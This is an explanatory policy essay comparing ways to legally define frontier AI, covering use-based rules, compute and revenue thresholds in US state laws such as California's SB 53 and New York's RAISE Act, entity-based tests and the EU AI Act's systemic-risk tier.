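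Narayanan and Kapoor favour regulating use but are wary of lists like these. They argue that calling hiring or insurance "high-risk" may be a category error, because tasks within one field differ more than the fields do. Software that rejects job applicants can do far more harm than software that turns their scanned CVs into text. Colorado's legislators partly met this objection by exempting clerical uses and narrow procedural tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose a sharp legal line between automated and human decisions, because it gives companies little reason to develop intermediate forms of oversight.

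### Objections to the word "frontier"

Some critics think the category itself does damage. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, a campaigner for responsible innovation who took part in the event, complained that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda. In a post quoted in Nerlich's *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023), Stilgoe wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". On this account, companies that choose the category also choose what gets discussed, and a summit about frontier AI will spend little time on welfare software.

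Others object to the frontier metaphor. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) argues that the idea of land up for grabs gave people permission for imperialism and exploitation in American history, and that the same could easily happen with AI. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) also treats the choice of words as a source of harm and calls on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'".

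These are good reasons to use the word carefully, but they settle little about regulation. A legislature can impose the same duties on the same companies under another name, as the EU has done with "systemic risk", and a term that suits the industry can still identify models with unusual dangers. The charge that talk of future systems distracts from present harm is stronger, because officials have limited time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* responds by defending ethical work on future systems, as long as that work stays within what people can reasonably foresee from today's AI and the societies that will use it.

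Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that try to restrict powerful models to a few organisations, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. They think such policies would be very hard to enforce because knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread. They also think the policies would leave many products dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. They regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, which changes society gradually as organisations learn to use it. If so, discrimination, job losses and the concentration of power deserve more attention than catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a speculative risk because nobody yet knows whether its probability is above zero.

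*AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes the central inference, arguing that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author still suspects that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions are right, but for the opposite reason, that AI is abnormal and countries therefore cannot safely slow their own defences.

Regulators can also reject the model as the unit of regulation without choosing uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news", but proposes regulating the companies that build frontier models.

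### Hazards without a declared use

Use-based rules depend on someone disclosing the use, as when a software company states that its product screens CVs and an employer tells applicants about it. Someone planning a cyberattack will not disclose it, and the attack is already illegal, so another rule about uses adds little in that case. Requiring developers to find out what a model can do before an attacker gets hold of it might help.

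Sexton reported that by May 2026 the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were so effective at attacking and defending computer systems that the companies had given access only to selected organisations, so that these could patch their software first. The models had this ability before any customer used them, and neither the EU's high-risk list nor Colorado's statute would have required the companies to look for it. Nor would either have required them to look for hazards that involve no customer, such as the theft of a model's weights.

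Kapoor and Narayanan responded to this kind of objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers can be unknown even to its developers, which might justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their point about slow adoption does not address this, since an attacker can do harm without reorganising a business. They rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and they became standard equipment for defenders. The essay also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would hinder an attacker whether or not the attacker used AI.

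Most of these measures involve securing hospitals, power grids and laboratories rather than regulating AI models or their uses. This takes money and cooperation among many institutions, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been poor at it. They also see some value in voluntary testing of models before release, because it could give defenders time to prepare. Even prominent advocates of regulating use therefore leave room for some measures aimed at models. Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted rules for frontier development, conceded that, depending on how the technology develops, more effort might have to go into regulating use and into protecting society from dangerous uses that nobody can stop.

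Banning a use can sometimes place duties on the developer. Through the Digital Omnibus, the EU banned AI systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also banned other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The developer of a general image generator therefore has to act before anyone misuses it. This approach works because legislators could describe the forbidden output precisely, which they cannot do for an ability nobody has discovered yet.

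The number of uses also makes a purely use-based system difficult. Suppose 5,000 employers use the same model, and it gives slightly lower ratings to applicants with foreign-sounding names. Each employer would have to discover the flaw separately, without access to the training data, whereas the developer could test for it once. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The developer's tests cannot show whether a particular shop is choosing good managers. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) wants each kind of system to have rules that match its harms, and with a general-purpose model some harms begin with the developer and others with the employer.

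### A frontier model that screens job applicants

Imagine a Denver retailer that advertises 20 management jobs in February 2027 and receives 1,000 applications. It buys a screening product that a software vendor built on the most capable model available from a large AI developer. The product scores every application out of 100, and the retailer interviews the 60 highest-scoring applicants.

The scores decide who gets an interview, so Colorado's rules apply, assuming they take effect on schedule. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool, and can do so with a prominent notice on its jobs page. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played. Rejected applicants can then ask for the tool's name and the kinds of personal data it used, and can correct factual errors, such as a misread employment date, but not the score itself.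 They can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision and does not simply defer to the score. The retailer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a tenth of the 940 people who got no interview asked for one, it would have 94 applications to reconsider. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to also check the tools they use for promotion, pay and performance management against the same law.

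The vendor must give the retailer documentation, including the product's known limitations, and notice of updates likely to affect the product's results. The AI developer may owe neither of them anything under the statute. The Colorado General Assembly excluded companies whose components end up in a screening tool without their actual knowledge. It also excluded general chatbots if nobody markets or sets them up for such decisions and the terms of use prohibit it. If the developer falls outside the law and then changes its model, the vendor may notice only when the scores shift, unless its contract requires the developer to warn it. Contracts cannot move all of the risk, because Colorado voids clauses that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026).

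A change of instructions alone can change how the law treats the use of a general-purpose model. If a recruiter asks only for a summary of each application, and reads the summaries before deciding, Colorado's exemption for summarising tools probably applies. If the recruiter asks the same model to rank the applicants, the exemption does not apply. Yet a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can keep them from getting the job, just as a low score can.

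The developer has separate duties under state frontier laws, whether or not anyone uses its model for hiring. Those laws address catastrophes, which Maldonado summarises as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and are not designed to protect civil rights. The developer could comply with all of them even if its model treats applicants unfairly, and the retailer could select applicants fairly using a model that would help a stranger attack a power grid. If the vendor switched to a small open-weight model, the frontier duties would no longer relate to the product, but the retailer would still owe its applicants the same notices and reviews.

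In the EU, the vendor would have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, because it sells the product for recruitment. An employer might instead set up a general-purpose chatbot to filter applications. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become its provider. The employer would then be responsible for the system's risk management and technical documentation, even though it did not train the underlying model and cannot inspect it. It would have to rely on the information that the model's developer supplies under the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models.

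## The case for a fixed threshold of training compute and company size

Rules about hiring or lending place few duties on the company that trains a general-purpose model. To regulate that company, US lawmakers have mostly used a numerical threshold instead of a phrase such as "the most advanced models". A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it, regardless of what competitors have released since. Several laws also set a threshold for the developer's size, usually measured by annual revenue, and reserve the heavier duties for companies that exceed both thresholds.

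### Why legislators wanted a bright line

In law, a bright line is a test that leaves almost no room for judgement, such as a speed limit rather than a duty to drive carefully. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and colleagues (2024) argue that a vague definition would lead some companies to comply with rules that did not apply to them and others to break the law without realising it. They add that the public would pay for more litigation and get less protection.

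Developers can calculate training compute before they start. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below the threshold. If the company also expects to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP in post-training, the total will be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so its lawyers can prepare months ahead.

Training compute and company size can be measured earlier than the alternatives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up, compared four things a legislature could measure: the developer's size, the cost of training (including compute), the finished model's test results, and its impact, such as its number of users. Test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. A government can hardly require care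 over training data if the developer learns only once the model is on sale that the law applies. The working group thought test results and impact were closest to what safety laws are meant to address. But experts had not agreed on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it.

Compute also leaves less room for dispute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), also from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as objective, quantifiable and verifiable after training. When a company rents chips, the data centre has records of it. The working group considered outside checks important because an earlier AI law in New York had shown that a policy can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

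A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to danger. The link comes from scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add parameters, data and compute. Caputo (2025) explains that these laws let regulators roughly predict what a training run would produce and track the few companies buying enough chips for a large one. Caputo also saw growing evidence that this pattern was ending.

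A high threshold spares small firms, so they don't need a special exemption. Pistillo and colleagues note that most universities and individual researchers can't do cutting-edge training, because it costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated that training with 10^26 FLOP would cost $100 million or more, so nobody would cross a threshold set at that level by accident.

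The lawyers who favour compute thresholds do not regard them as a measure of danger. Bullock and colleagues point out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A rule based on two proxies can stop serving its purpose, especially if companies adjust their training compute to stay below the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the threshold to act as a filter for deciding which models need a closer look, and they want some way to update it. The California working group also advised against using compute alone and thought it might work best as an inexpensive first screen. If the screen catches a harmless model, its developer will run some tests and find little. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because then nobody has to test it.

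### The federal order and California's first attempt

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It gave two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The longer one described models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to be good at them. Its examples of these tasks involved weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control, and were close to those of Anderljung and colleagues. The shorter one covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

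Biden's order required the Commerce Department to write detailed technical conditions and update them regularly. The short definition applied until the department wrote them. A developer could use its own records to check whether a model met the short definition, whereas the long definition required a judgement about what the model could do. The threshold triggered only duties to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

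California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that amount. After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the performance condition with a cost condition. The final version covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud-computing prices.

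Changing "or" to "and" reversed how the bill would have aged. Under the May version, coverage would have widened as better algorithms let smaller training runs match the performance of 2024. Under the final version, it would have narrowed as computing became cheaper. If one dollar buys r operations, then $100 million buys 10^8 × r, and the effective threshold T is:

T = the larger of 10^26 and 10^8 × r

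The two conditions cover the same models when r, the number of operations a dollar buys, is 10^18. In 2024 r was lower, so the cost condition excluded nothing at first, as Bullock and colleagues note. If r rose to 4 × 10^18, a model would need more than 4 × 10^26 operations to be covered. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure.

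SB 1047 also covered fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. A year later, he signed another of Wiener's bills that used the same compute figure.

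### What SB 53 counts, and whom it covers

That bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The company in the earlier example, with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of post-training, would therefore have a frontier model, even though its pretraining alone falls below the threshold.

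The legislature's definition of "frontier developer" covers only those who themselves use, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute. A start-up that downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^22 of its own is therefore almost certainly not a frontier developer, even though later work counts toward the model's total. A company that has begun a large enough training run is already a frontier developer, even if it never finishes the run.

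Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

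The stricter duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from their internal use of their models. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these companies. A company has to exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds before most of the law applies to it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

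The revenue test was a late addition. In a California Legislature analysis of an early draft, Wiener argued that the compute threshold alone singled out companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. In July 2025, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, proposed adding a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening start-ups. The committee's September analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $500 million figure is therefore better understood as a political compromise than as an estimate of where danger begins.

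Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A frontier developer with revenue of $499 million must publish a page of basic facts about each model, while one with $501 million must run a full risk-management programme and make it public.

The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models the law leaves out, those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law.

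### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished with SB 53. The version it passed relied more on cost than SB 53 did. A frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million. A model distilled from one of these also counted, even if it fell below those thresholds, as long as its own compute cost more than $5 million. The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, and it exempted universities' academic research.

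Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite parts of it. The amendments of March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test of $500 million in place of the spending test. A developer that spends heavily but has little revenue could have faced the full duties under the original text but avoids the heavier ones under the amended text. The benefit is that companies have fewer differences between the two states' laws to deal with. Some differences remain, including the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that large developers will have 72 hours to do so once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

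Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing California's SB 53, says that California's law inspired those in New York and Illinois. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had given up a similar requirement.

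| Text | Model trigger | What is counted | Company test | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Compute used to train the model | None | Commerce Department |
| California SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training run, with a separate test for fine-tuning | None | State agency for compute from 2027; legislature for cost |
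| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Original training and the developer's later modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Legislature, after annual recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Compute and its cost | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Legislature |
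| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier models, on the pattern of SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Legislature |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, finds that they share core requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, whereas SB 1047, California's earlier bill, would also have bound compute providers and auditors.

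A crude threshold is easier to defend when the duties it triggers are light. If a law mostly requires companies to publish what they already do, covering a model unnecessarily does little harm. That mistake would matter much more if companies above the threshold needed a licence or had to stop training.

### Who may change the number

A fixed threshold needs someone to revise it, and California's legislators changed their minds about who that should be. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the state attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, starting by January 2027. The attorney general would have had to consider international standards, consult industry, academics and open-source developers, and prefer definitions that companies could apply before training and outsiders could check.

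This power did not extend to poorly funded developers or developers well behind the frontier. If the attorney general found that they might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only propose a remedy, and bringing them under the law required a new statute. Even the more flexible draft was therefore designed to follow the leading companies rather than to cover any developer that posed a danger.

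By September, legislators had removed the power. The final act instead requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the Assembly committee, the department may suggest criteria other than compute and revenue, such as model capabilities. Only the legislature can adopt them. Ordinary California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made at the end of 2026 would not normally change the definitions before 2028.

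The California working group asked for a way to update thresholds and to replace the measure itself, for example by moving from compute to test results. SB 53 provides for regular advice on both but no quick way to act on it. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

Legislators had reasons to keep control of the definition. Bullock and colleagues explain that a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court than one written by an agency. But agencies can act faster and often know more about the subject. A legislature can combine these advantages by passing a broad definition and leaving the details to an agency, much as Biden's order left them to the Commerce Department. California's final choice makes the threshold more predictable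 for companies but slower to correct if it proves wrong.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), another Carnegie paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan accept that the law often needs a rough proxy. They think training compute is a poor one and the size of a company's AI research budget would be better.

Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument concerns how to count training compute. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the system crashes, and engineers repeat 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of work from an earlier checkpoint. Counting the repeated work brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and puts the model over the threshold, while excluding it keeps the model under. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, and how to treat a model that keeps learning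 after release. Each question has several reasonable answers, and different states could choose different ones. The choice makes no difference to a developer that uses ten times the threshold amount, but a developer near the threshold has an incentive to pick the most convenient method. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes common accounting standards partly to reduce such gaming.

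Their other argument is that rules applied to one model at a time would miss some of the risks they fear, because those risks come from how a company behaves. This would be true even if everyone counted compute perfectly. A developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine models that are fairly harmless separately, such as a capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weaker model that does.

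Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because a failure in one part of it can make a financial product elsewhere risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect AI to be more like banking because developers keep changing their models and the software around them after release. If a law covers the company, regulators also don't have to decide when an updated model becomes a "new" one. The law could instead require the company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found.

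Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They argue that legislators would seldom need to change such a test, because the group of companies with budgets this large changes more slowly than the models do.

Measuring spending avoids a weakness of SB 53's revenue test. Imagine an independent laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors, has no revenue, and spends $250 million a month developing its first large model. Under SB 53, it cannot be a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, no matter how capable its model is. The sample law would cover it from the first month, because it plans to spend $3 billion that year.

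The California working group was more sceptical of company tests. It warned that ordinary measures of size, such as staff numbers, can miss small companies with influential models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These measures can also cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this second error by also requiring a frontier model, so it doesn't apply to a supermarket chain just because the chain has billions in sales. A test of AI spending avoids it too, but neither approach would necessarily cover a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

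One objection Ball and Ramakrishnan consider is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. Their reply is fairly convincing, and SB 53 already adds up the revenue of affiliates.

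The second objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to many developers far behind the leaders. The authors concede that they have no very good answer. They think the leading companies would still need special rules then, and that governments would have to invest heavily in protecting infrastructure. The concession is large because a company test would then be useful only for the risks that big companies create.

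The spending test in their sample law is also not a perfectly bright line. The $1 billion figure is exact, but someone must still decide which research counts toward it. The law refers to models meant to show reasoning comparable to "typical human cognition", and it would be hard to decide which employees' salaries to count by that standard.

They also discuss a compromise, as a possible intermediate step, in which a single large model brings the whole company under the law. SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later, is close to this. A company that trains one model with more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer, and a large developer's framework must address internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. But the framework applies to the company's frontier models, so a stolen training method or a dangerous smaller model may fall outside it.

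### The spending test in SB 27

In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced official recommendations that included limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The next month, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would put a spending test into law. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes SB 27 as much more aggressive than its companion, AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

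SB 27 applies its main limits to a "very large frontier developer". According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical laboratory spending $250 million a month would pass $1 billion in its fifth month if all of that spending counted, but it would also need to have trained a model above the compute threshold to meet the definition.

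Such a company would have to do more than publish documents. From April 2027 it could devote only a set share of its compute to frontier research and development. It would also have to wait for a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate that research. The bill leaves the share and the waiting period blank for now. Because of these limits, whether a company falls just above or just below the threshold could matter a great deal to it.

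Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, but they expect companies to look for ways around the test. Only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company could move research to smaller models. It might also benefit from research that start-ups do using its models, and that research would not count towards its own compute limit. The bill lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power, so a developer could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

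Congress could make much of this irrelevant. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

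## The case for a threshold that moves with the most advanced models

When President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold in October 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first to cross it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Developers have kept making their training runs larger, so more models exceed the threshold each year, including many that competitors have overtaken. Supporters of a relative threshold want it to rise with the leading models, so that the law always covers only a small group of the most advanced ones.

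Supporters of a moving threshold argue mainly that the duties placed on frontier models are exceptional. Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports take up developers' money and officials' time, and they are easiest to justify for models with abilities that nobody has dealt with before. Once a model has been in use for two years and dozens of others can do the same things, people know far more about how it behaves.

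Maldonado made this case for the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026. She sees no strong technical basis for the thresholds now in law. She calls the cost of covering harmless models a "compliance tax" and argues that rules meant for exceptional cases lose their focus if they apply to a large part of the market. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write a "dynamic definition" with industry's help and update it regularly.

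Sexton, writing for Third Way in May 2026, counted seven frontier models, each from a different developer, but did not say how close to the best a model had to be to qualify. Sexton accepts training compute as a workable proxy for now, but expects the case for flexibility to grow as more models cross the thresholds. Sexton would give the federal government the power to adjust the definition, because developers release their models across state and national borders.

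Both authors want a definition that is dynamic and based on capabilities, but these aims can conflict. A threshold that moves with the most advanced models covers only a few of them, whatever they can do, while one based on dangerous capabilities could cover one model or a hundred. If 30 developers could all build models that help people make biological weapons, the moving threshold would exempt most of them and the capability threshold would exempt none.

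### How fast the numbers grow

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They first projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They ran this simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the share of compute that went into the largest training run.

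The median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a median of only 14 to 16 models a year.

These figures are not directly comparable, because 165 and 81 are totals built up over several years, while 14 to 16 is the number of new models in a single year. Subtracting each year's total from the next gives a fairer comparison. (The subtraction is approximate, since the difference between two medians is not exactly the median difference.)

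| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

In 2028 the gap is about threefold for the EU threshold and twofold for the American threshold of 10^26, much smaller than the headline figures suggest. In 2025 the relative threshold covers twice as many models as the American one.

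The steadiness of the last column follows largely from how Kumar and Manning built their model. Let s be the largest run's share of all training compute, and let a be the average size of the models within a factor of ten of it, as a fraction of the largest. If those models together receive 90% of the compute, their number N is roughly:

N ≈ 0.9 / (s × a)

With s at 0.16, near the middle of the range they used, and a at 0.4, N is about 14. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. Total compute does not appear in the formula, so N stays the same however fast the industry grows, as long as the leading developers' share of compute does not change. If many more companies could afford the largest runs, s would fall and N would rise.

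Kumar and Manning tested their model on those four years, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. This is weak evidence because they had also used data from those years to build the model. Its estimate of 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 is better evidence, since the recorded number was 24, although they had entered the size of that year's largest run themselves. The forecasts are probably too low because their database covers only models notable for their cost, popularity, performance or influence. But the forecasts also include models released only in China, to which EU law would not apply.

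Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the database, published its own projection in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. It expects only about 11 new models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the largest training run's compute (3 to 56 across its scenarios). The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they rely on the same data.

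Actual counts are harder to keep current. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models up to mid-2025, and another 22 that might exceed the threshold but probably don't.

### Training runs of 2023 and 2026 compared

Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, making it the largest known run of 2023. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would therefore have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the end of that year.

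Few developers now publish their models' training compute, so the 2026 figures here are illustrative. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so one more year of growth would give a largest run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and a relative threshold of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

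| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Above a tenth of that year's largest run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical smaller run, 2023 | 8 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hypothetical small run, 2026 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Hypothetical medium run, 2026 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
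| Hypothetical largest run, 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2023 the relative threshold is the strictest of the three, and it covers a training run that both fixed thresholds miss. By 2026 it is the most lenient. California's SB 53 would cover a run almost ten times the size of GPT-4's, but the relative threshold exempts it.

### How the EU combines a fixed number with a moving comparison

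The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test for the lower tier, which a model meets if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B meets it. A system that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not count, because its range of tasks is too narrow. Companies that provide models in this tier must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, although many open-source developers are exempt from the documentation requirement.

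Developers of models in the upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have additional safety duties, even if their models are open source. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the EU's code of practice narrows the risks to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This is close to the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, but the European Commission has chosen the floating reading over the dated one and expects the required level to change over time. In earlier answers, the Commission had also tied systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Neither Commission text is binding,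 and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

Since such a comparison is hard to apply, legislators added a numerical threshold. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose a Dutch company plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for 2027. It must estimate the compute before pretraining begins. Because the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. A company whose estimate fell just below the threshold would not have to notify anyone yet, but it would have to keep tracking its compute, since later training could push the model over the threshold.

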